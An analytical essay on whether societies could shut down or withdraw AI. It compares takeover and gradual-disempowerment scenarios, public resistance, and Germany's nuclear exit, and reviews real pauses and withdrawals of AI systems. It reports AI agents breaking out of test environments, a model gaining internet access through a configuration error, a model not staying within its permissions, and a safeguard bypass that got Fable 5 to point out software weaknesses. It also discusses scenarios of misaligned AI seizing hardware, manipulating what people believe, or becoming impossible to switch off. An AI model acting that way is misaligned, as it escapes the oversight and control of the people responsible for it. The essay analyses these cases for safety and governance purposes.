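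| Production web | Only early on | Yes, until the firms fortify their facilities | Perhaps, by making people certain sooner | Disputed; hard once people depend on the firms |
| Gradual disempowerment | Buys time | Yes, if people do work that matters | No | No, according to the paper; critics disagree |
| *AI 2027*, later models | Yes, if its terms keep the off-switch | No | Yes for DeepCent-2; no reason to stop Safer-4 | No |

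These are judgements about fiction and argument, and several could reasonably be made differently. Combining changes would work better than making only one. For example, an agreement together with fallbacks would remove both reasons that governments in version 1c can't act.

None of the four changes directly removes people's contentment, some of which is manufactured. In version 1d of the production web, automated organisations choose news articles that make almost everyone think well of them. In Christiano's 2021 story, people are mostly happy because the systems predict what would make them unhappy and avoid it. AI that people could understand would let them see that the news was selected, and perhaps what they had missed while they were happy.

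But some people would like their new homes and medicines just as much after learning all the facts. If they still preferred to keep AI, it would be odd to say that something had blocked a shutdown, because they would have decided against one. The worry would then be about people who had no part in the decision, or who changed their minds after it was too late to reverse it.

### Which scenarios need misaligned AI?

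Part II of Christiano's 2019 post and the end of his 2021 story both depend on AI systems having the wrong goals. In one of several versions of the wrong goal he considers in the later story, a system cares only about its own recorded score, so it needs to seize only the hardware it runs on instead of every sensor in the world. But rivalry is enough to take away a country's option of stopping alone much earlier in that story, while the systems still seem to be behaving well.

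In version 1c of the production web, the shutdown citizens ask for could fail even if every machine obeyed its owner, because the owners and the people who depend on the firms might fight to keep the firms running. The extinction that follows also requires either machines that no longer serve their owners or owners who don't care what happens to others. The gradual disempowerment argument is meant to work without misaligned AI systems, though its critics dispute that it does.

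A commenter on Critch's post described another way to lose control without misaligned goals. Military leaders hand decisions to well-intentioned AI systems that are less competent at war than everyone thinks. The systems recommend threats that trigger automatically and persuade the leaders in good faith that this is safe. When a war starts, the leaders could in principle take back control, but everything is happening so fast that they trust the systems to fight it better. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to be given such authority should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see a system do well at many other tasks and assume it was good at this one too.

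*AI 2027* most clearly separates whether an AI is aligned from whether it can be shut down. OpenBrain switches off the misaligned Agent-4, while the aligned Safer-4 helps build a successor that nobody can switch off. A government with good evidence that its AI was aligned would still have to find out whether it could withdraw the AI.

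## Do the scenarios underrate resistance to AI?

People who want to withdraw AI fail in nearly all of these stories. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they fail too easily in some of them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he accepts that AI might gradually take influence away from people, but objects that the scenarios describing this contain only feedback that makes the danger worse, so societies slide towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

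He mainly criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the usual, "decisive" one, the catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, harms that each look survivable build up until they pass a critical threshold. In her example, manipulation, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption and rights violations together weaken society's ability to cope, until a run of bad events causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to a frog in slowly heated water. Jedlička in effect objects that people would notice the danger and act before it was too late.

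An invented example shows how much AI's spread could slow if resistance grew along with it. Suppose AI does 10% of a country's work, and its share grows by a quarter each year because the savings pay for more automation. After ten years it does 93%. Now suppose that for every 1% of the work AI does, strikes, boycotts and new laws take half a percentage point off that growth rate. AI's share is then only about 37% after ten years, and it never passes 50%, the level at which growth stops.

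### How people might change AI's course

People respond to what they think is happening, whether or not they are right. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Likewise, if the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, AI companies will still face the anger. People can therefore demand that AI be withdrawn before anyone proves harm, which matters in scenarios where the proof comes too late. But people can also misjudge in AI's favour, and trust a dangerous system because everyone around them does.

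People also organise against new technology. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. He adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

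These precedents are good evidence that people will resist, but much weaker evidence that they will succeed. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the textile industry kept mechanising. The writers won limits on how studios could use AI after striking for almost five months, but they were striking against studios that still needed them.

Jedlička also expects resistance to provoke a defence of AI. People whose livelihoods depend on the industry could join its owners in a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while those who have lost their jobs or their autonomy could form a movement against it.

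Early choices can then fix a technology's path for generations. A British law of 1846 settled a fight between railway companies over the width of their tracks. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. Jedlička thinks decisions about AI, such as whether developers publish their models' weights, could have similarly lasting effects. A government that wants to withdraw a model can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Lock-in only partly supports Jedlička's case, because while it gives early protesters a chance to change the path, it also makes whichever path wins harder for later protesters to change.

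Countries will probably also adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička contrasts the European Union's stricter laws and stronger social protection with the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy and the mostly voluntary approach in the United States. He therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose their influence in the same way. For example, if Europe automated more slowly than America, it might still have engineers who could run a power grid by hand when America had none left, and they could train others.

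His last two mechanisms, attachment and reactance, have opposite effects. He cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and treated them as a source of security while their mothers were away. Children who grow up with talking robots might later fight to keep them. Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that seems to be under threat. A man whose robot carer keeps correcting his diet may come to hate it, even if its advice is good. Jedlička considers both outcomes plausible, so his mechanisms include some that would make AI harder to withdraw.

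### A social singularity

Writers on AI often use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička proposes that a "social singularity" could come first, a break in how society behaves that people cause because they expect the technological one. For example, voters in several countries might become convinced in 2029 that superintelligence is a year away and elect governments that seize datacentres, while investors sell their shares in AI companies. Even if the forecast was wrong by twenty years, the reaction would have changed how AI developed.

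Predicting runaway AI might in this way prevent it, though Jedlička doesn't promise that it would. People might ignore the warnings, and a government that suppressed the unrest could end up stronger for decades.

In the production web, people become certain too late. The idea is most useful because people who act on an expectation could act years earlier, while former workers can still come back.

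Jedlička defines a social singularity by its effect, as a response powerful enough to redirect AI. Nobody could tell beforehand whether a particular protest was the start of one, and he gives no threshold. He also says such upheavals are notoriously hard to foresee, as revolutions often are even for the people in them. The concept can therefore add a branch to the gradual scenarios, but it doesn't show that the branch is likely. Jedlička offers his framework as a way to widen the range of scenarios and denies that it is a complete predictive model.

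### Where the four accounts put resistance

Of the four accounts, Jedlička analyses only *Gradual Disempowerment* in depth. His charge fits the others less well.

Christiano's stories include plenty of resistance, from the badly aimed public reforms of 2019 to the repeated corrections of 2021, but his quiet endings assume that people don't push back very hard. Jedlička's history gives some reason to doubt this. If people did push back harder, though, Christiano would expect violent conflict, which isn't obviously better.

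Critch described a group similar to Jedlička's AI-loyalists five years before him. In version 1c, citizens ask for a shutdown, and some people would fight for the firms if a government granted it. But Critch doesn't say how many people would fight on each side, or why no government would risk a shutdown. Version 1d, in which homeowners receive gifts, gives a more detailed account of how resistance could fail.

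In *AI 2027*, 10,000 people protest in Washington, and the leak and the committee vote lead to Agent-4's shutdown. Jedlička thinks this kind of scenario may be closer to reality than the gradual ones, because it takes rivalry between America and China seriously. Still, the resistance that works comes mostly from a few insiders, and the voters who, in March 2028, want AI to stop never find a candidate. Jedlička would presumably expect some of them to start a political party.

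The charge fits Kulveit and colleagues best, because they discuss revolt only in passing and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Jedlička goes slightly too far when he calls the feedback in their scenario exclusively harmful, because governments in it may try to protect jobs before corporate lobbying defeats them. He also treats weak resistance as an oversight, but it follows from their argument that people lose leverage once nobody needs their work.

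Suppose, in the earlier example, that the force of public resistance also depends on how much of the work people still do. When AI does half the work, strikes and boycotts have only half their former effect. Under this assumption, AI's growth rate never falls below 12.5% a year, and AI ends up doing all the work. To stop AI's growth, public resistance would have to start out more than twice as strong and succeed before AI did half the work.

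Jedlička doesn't really answer this point. His precedents all come from times when employers and rulers needed most people, and the Luddites lost even then. He could reply that serious resistance might begin while people are still needed, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't rule that out.

### Does competition defeat resistance?

Jedlička calls the gradual scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning they assume that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, defended a version of that view in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He noted that people mostly use the term to dismiss claims they dislike. In his view, determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. A historian who studies one factory sees people arguing and choosing, while someone who compares many societies over centuries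 sees them converge on the same useful technologies.

Dafoe attributes this to military and economic competition. A society can refuse a technology that would make it stronger, but it then becomes weaker than the societies that adopt the technology. Eventually it either adopts the technology too or loses markets, territory or its independence. Resistance could therefore succeed in many places without changing the overall result.

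*Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) examines how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. "Anarchy" here means that no authority stands above states. If competition can reshape a state, it could also weaken the institutions through which people resist AI. For example, a government might stop consulting unions about automation because its rivals gained by not consulting theirs.

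*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. States compete for security even if they don't want to dominate, because threats can emerge unexpectedly and other states might not help. AI that automates labour could decide which economies are competitive, and AI weapons could let one state dominate its rivals. So a government might fully agree with the protesters and still refuse to do what they ask.

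This is the best reply available in defence of the scenarios, and it uses one of Jedlička's own points against him. He expects some societies to be saved because countries will resist AI to different degrees. But if they do, those that resist most will fall behind their competitors.

However, competition puts countries that resist AI at a disadvantage only if AI makes the countries that adopt it stronger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. The paper argues that, on the same assumptions, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. A government that accepted this would have much less reason to fear being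 second, but its rivals would have to accept it too. If one of them races anyway and loses control, the countries that held back may suffer just as much.

Unrest could also weaken the countries that adopt AI. A country that automated quickly and then had to fight its own unemployed might fall behind a slower and calmer neighbour. Jedlička doesn't make this argument, but his account of conflict within states supports it. If it is right, cautious countries would sometimes have a competitive advantage.

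Competitive pressure also varies over time and can take decades to work. A rival whose economy grows three percentage points a year faster than a cautious country's needs more than 20 years to double its relative size, but only about one year if its economy doubles annually while the cautious country barely grows. Japan's rulers neglected firearms for some two centuries, while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. They could no longer do so safely after American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan had a modern army within a few decades. Opponents of AI may need far less time. If they could hold it back until researchers knew how to make it safe, it wouldn't matter much that competition would have beaten them eventually.

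### Germany gives up nuclear power

Germany's exit from nuclear power is a test case for both sides of the argument, because a rich country gave up a technology it relied on while some of its neighbours kept theirs. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the Green Party grew partly out of their movement. In 2000, when reactors produced just under 30% of Germany's electricity, a government that included the Greens agreed with the power companies to phase them out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, when their share was about 22%, but reversed that decision within months, after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011.

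Eight of the 17 reactors closed that year. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three running for three and a half months past their deadline, but still closed them in April 2023. The exit took about 23 years from the first agreement and 12 from the final decision.

Much of this seems to fit Jedlička's account. German reactors were no more dangerous in April 2011 than in February, but far more people now saw them as a threat, and a movement with decades of practice was ready to take advantage of that. The owners, who had welcomed the 2010 extension, also fought back. They sued when they lost it and in 2021 secured about €2.4 billion in compensation.

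Between 2010 and 2023, Germany's output of renewable electricity grew by more than its reactors had produced in 2010. But much of that growth would have happened without the nuclear exit, and it could have replaced more coal if the reactors had kept running. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data on power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels shortened people's lives.

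Kharecha and Sato (2019) estimated that Germany and Japan together could have prevented about 28,000 early deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting power from fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. Someone who fears reactor accidents or nuclear waste enough might still prefer the nuclear exit, but Jarvis and his co-authors thought policymakers would have to overestimate the danger considerably to justify it on those grounds.

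Even €8 billion a year was only about a quarter of one per cent of the German economy at the time. Most of that cost came from deaths from air pollution, which gave rival countries no advantage, so the competitive pressure Dafoe describes was weak. The case supports Jedlička's claim that an organised public can make a rich country abandon a technology over its owners' objections. It doesn't show whether the public could have done so if the exit had put Germany far behind its rivals.

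The comparison with AI is weak in other ways. Germany gave up only one source of electricity, which is closer to banning one kind of AI system than to running an economy without any. It already had coal and gas plants, with staff who knew how to run them. It hadn't connected a new reactor to the grid since 1989, so its dependence on nuclear power was shrinking when the final decision came, whereas dependence on AI in these scenarios grows every year. The phase-out took another 12 years after that decision, which is longer than the whole story of *AI 2027*. Unlike a reactor, an AI system can also be copied onto a server abroad, and it can give people advice and company.

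Germany could also import electricity when it ran short, including from France, which had kept its reactors. A country that closed its own AI datacentres could similarly buy AI services from abroad. It would still depend on AI, but only a foreign company or government could switch those systems off.

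## What have real pauses and withdrawals of AI shown?

Governments and companies have stopped several AI systems since 2023, though no country has tried to give up AI the way Germany gave up nuclear power. Some stops took away systems people were using, which gives some idea of how much they depended on them. Others only paused the training of new models. Users lose nothing during a training pause, so it can show whether a developer would let rivals catch up, but not whether anyone could cope without AI.

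| Case | Who decided | What stopped | For how long | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | The whole service | About four weeks | GitHub Copilot, or ChatGPT through a workaround |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | One model in ChatGPT | A few days or less | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | The same model | Permanently | Newer models |
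| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government and Anthropic | Both models | Up to 19 days | Older Claude models and rivals' models |
| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks | OpenAI's released products |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI's released products |

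Nobody in any of these cases had to do without AI altogether.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a massive scale to train its models. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

The authority acted to protect privacy, but the block also created a natural experiment, because Italian programmers suddenly lost a tool that their neighbours kept. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps a public record of activity in open projects, so economists could compare changes in Italy with changes elsewhere. Suppose Italian programmers submit 100 pieces of code a day before the block and 90 after it, while French programmers go from 100 to 96 because Easter is coming. Economists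 would then attribute 4 of the 10 lost pieces to Easter and 6 to the block.

The most dramatic result came out within three weeks, when *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% over the first two working days and then recovered. But the 50% refers only to the chance that a programmer who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a new version of some software on a given day, which fell from about 2.4% to about 1.2%. Broader counts of the same people's activity showed no clear change.

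Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compares the four working days before the block with the first four after it. They no longer found a significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of people's work, although Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other problems). For two working days, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something, and the quality of their work rose. Before the block, ChatGPT may have been giving them code with errors they couldn't spot, or it may have been distracting them.

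Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including four weeks after Italy's ChatGPT block ended. They estimate that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, or about a third of a day's work in a five-day week, and found that programmers took up fewer new programming languages. Novices lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a study period because software goes through repeated rounds of design, coding, testing and feedback. The weakness of their longer period is that it leaves more time for something other than the block to affect Italy but not France or Portugal.

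The block also affected financial analysts. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that analysts in Italy used less AI during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Their earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the block did more harm to the share prices of smaller and newer companies.

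On material dependence, these studies suggest that in the spring of 2023 a country acting alone could drop a leading AI service with modest losses. They are weak evidence about a country that has relied on AI for years. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so Italian workplaces still had the staff to do without it. Italians could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Claude and Bard as further alternatives, though Google didn't open Bard to users in the European Union until that July.

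Many Italians also seem to have bypassed the block. In the days after it began, Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Many employers forbid both on work computers, and Bonabi and colleagues concluded that workarounds hardly affected their estimates. Still, a government that wanted to permanently shut down an AI system would need to do more than block a website that keeps running abroad.

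### The model that users wanted back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 was ready to replace it. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the reversal came within 24 hours.

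Many users wrote about GPT-4o as a companion they had lost. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work, including one whose writer called its sudden loss a huge blow to their creative business. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked to have the earlier model back. Others just wanted a choice of models. A Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) called GPT-5 a disaster but felt better after finding the older models in the settings.

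Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal substitute. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together. Neither Wu's study nor Lai's can show how a typical user felt, because people who post under a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o mostly want it back, and the samples included only 6,270 accounts in Wu's study and 381 in Lai's.

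OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, when it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). That figure understates demand because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. Even so, 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Posts under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It said it had responded to the earlier complaints by making newer models friendlier and easier to customise.

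Users' attachment delayed the retirement of an OpenAI model by about six months, although the model did nothing to resist and a newer one was available. This supports the idea that people may keep an AI running because they are content with it, and it makes the officials in *AI 2027* who would hate to lose Agent-5 more believable. It is weak evidence that people would refuse to give up a dangerous system, because OpenAI presented the change mainly as an upgrade, and people may behave differently if they think a model could kill them. The protesters also had some leverage as paying customers who could cancel, whereas people in the later stages of the gradual disempowerment argument have lost most of that leverage.

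Lai found that taking away users' choice helped turn private complaints into a protest about rights, and concluded that how a company makes such a change can matter as much as the change itself. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice the second time. A company that had just discovered its model was dangerous might not be able to wait that long.

GPT-4o didn't disappear completely in February either. Developers could still use a version of it through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. In September 2025, OpenAI had already confirmed that ChatGPT might switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. A company can therefore withdraw a model from some conversations while users can still select it, or remove it from the app while developers keep using it.

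### Washington orders a model offline

In June 2026 the US government forced one of the world's most capable models offline three days after its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

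The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same. It trained a filter that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. The order had lasted 18 days, and the model had been unavailable for 19, by McCann's (2026) count in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

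Anthropic's post includes no estimate of what the suspension cost the company or its customers. In *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, the law firm Steptoe treats the suspension as a warning to teams that have settled on a single model, and advises them not to let anything critical depend on one. The advice is sensible, but few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and they could return to the model they had used the week before. The suspension is therefore even weaker evidence about material dependence than the Italian block.

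The withdrawal is better evidence about how much power governments have over AI companies. The US government got Anthropic, a leading company, to withdraw its best product almost at once. Governments in the production web scenario can't do this by the time citizens ask them to. But Anthropic cooperated, and neither model did anything to stop the withdrawal. Customers abroad had no say. A German company that used Fable 5 lost access to it because of a decision in Washington.

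The government and Anthropic took more than two weeks to settle their dispute, even though it concerned a specific bypass technique that they could test directly. Anthropic pointed out that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass is, and it has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Officials who had to decide whether an opaque model was hiding its goals would have much less evidence.

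The order applied to one company, so rivals could keep selling their models. Anthropic objected, in a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. It later asked for strong regulation that treats all of them equally. One would expect a company under competitive pressure to want this, but 18 days was too short to show how many customers Anthropic might have lost for good.

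### Pauses in training

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and to monitor more of what its models did. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's largest planned training runs were still on hold when it announced the pause in August, while smaller runs, other research and work on products continued. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had restarted its largest run on 28 August.

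On 20 September OpenAI paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that this pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. It ended after 11 days, on 1 October, and OpenAI now bars internet access while it trains those models.

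OpenAI tested its improved defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The company said the agents found ways out, which it then closed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI thus relied on AI to make further AI training safer, much as OpenBrain needs Agent-4 to help build its own replacement. If OpenAI had stopped using AI altogether, it would have lost one of its tools for finding these faults. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

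OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

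These decisions resemble the shutdown of Agent-4, because they mostly concerned models that the public didn't yet use. They show that developers will stop some work after their systems have visibly misbehaved, even while competitors carry on. But the stops were short, and OpenAI's two pauses add up to only 25 days. If OpenBrain, which starts two months ahead of DeepCent, had lost 25 days, it would still have been about five weeks ahead. If its rivals had been only a month behind, as in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, it would have kept a lead of a few days. The real pauses were also partial, so they probably delayed OpenAI by less than 25 days. It would be much harder for a company with close rivals to stop for long enough to lose its lead.

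The order of events also resembles the repeated repairs in Christiano's 2021 story. OpenAI's repairs may well keep working. But if they work as well as the story's repairs do at first, they will also remove the most obvious reason for a longer stop.

### Promises to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It did so when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest real example of rivalry in these cases, because the condition lets a company keep going when it has the most to lose by stopping. Anthropic still paused some kinds of training for a few weeks later that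 year, but this meant giving up much less than halting development would.

OpenAI has promised to respond to unacceptable risks, if necessary by slowing or stopping work on systems it can't adequately safeguard. It cites its August pause as an example. OpenAI itself decides which risks are unacceptable, just as OpenBrain's leaders have to judge the evidence against Agent-4.

Some people who build these systems have asked for a slower pace. People in the industry, including a member of OpenAI's technical staff, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026. Wu notes that they had to prove where they worked. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company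 Meta also builds advanced models, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. If Meta carried on alone, the other companies would have the same reason to keep going as they do now.

The US government could require all AI companies to slow down, but Donald Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Associated Press reported that he also vowed never to "stifle" AI. Three months earlier, his administration had forced Fable 5 offline over a single security report. A government may therefore quickly withdraw one model and still refuse to slow the industry. This resembles the slowdown branch of *AI 2027*, where officials help to stop Agent-4 and then support the race to build its successors.

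Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators with enough access could tell each company whether the other had paused, which would make it less risky for either to stop first. Without them, a rival may have to rely on public announcements, which can come late. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October.
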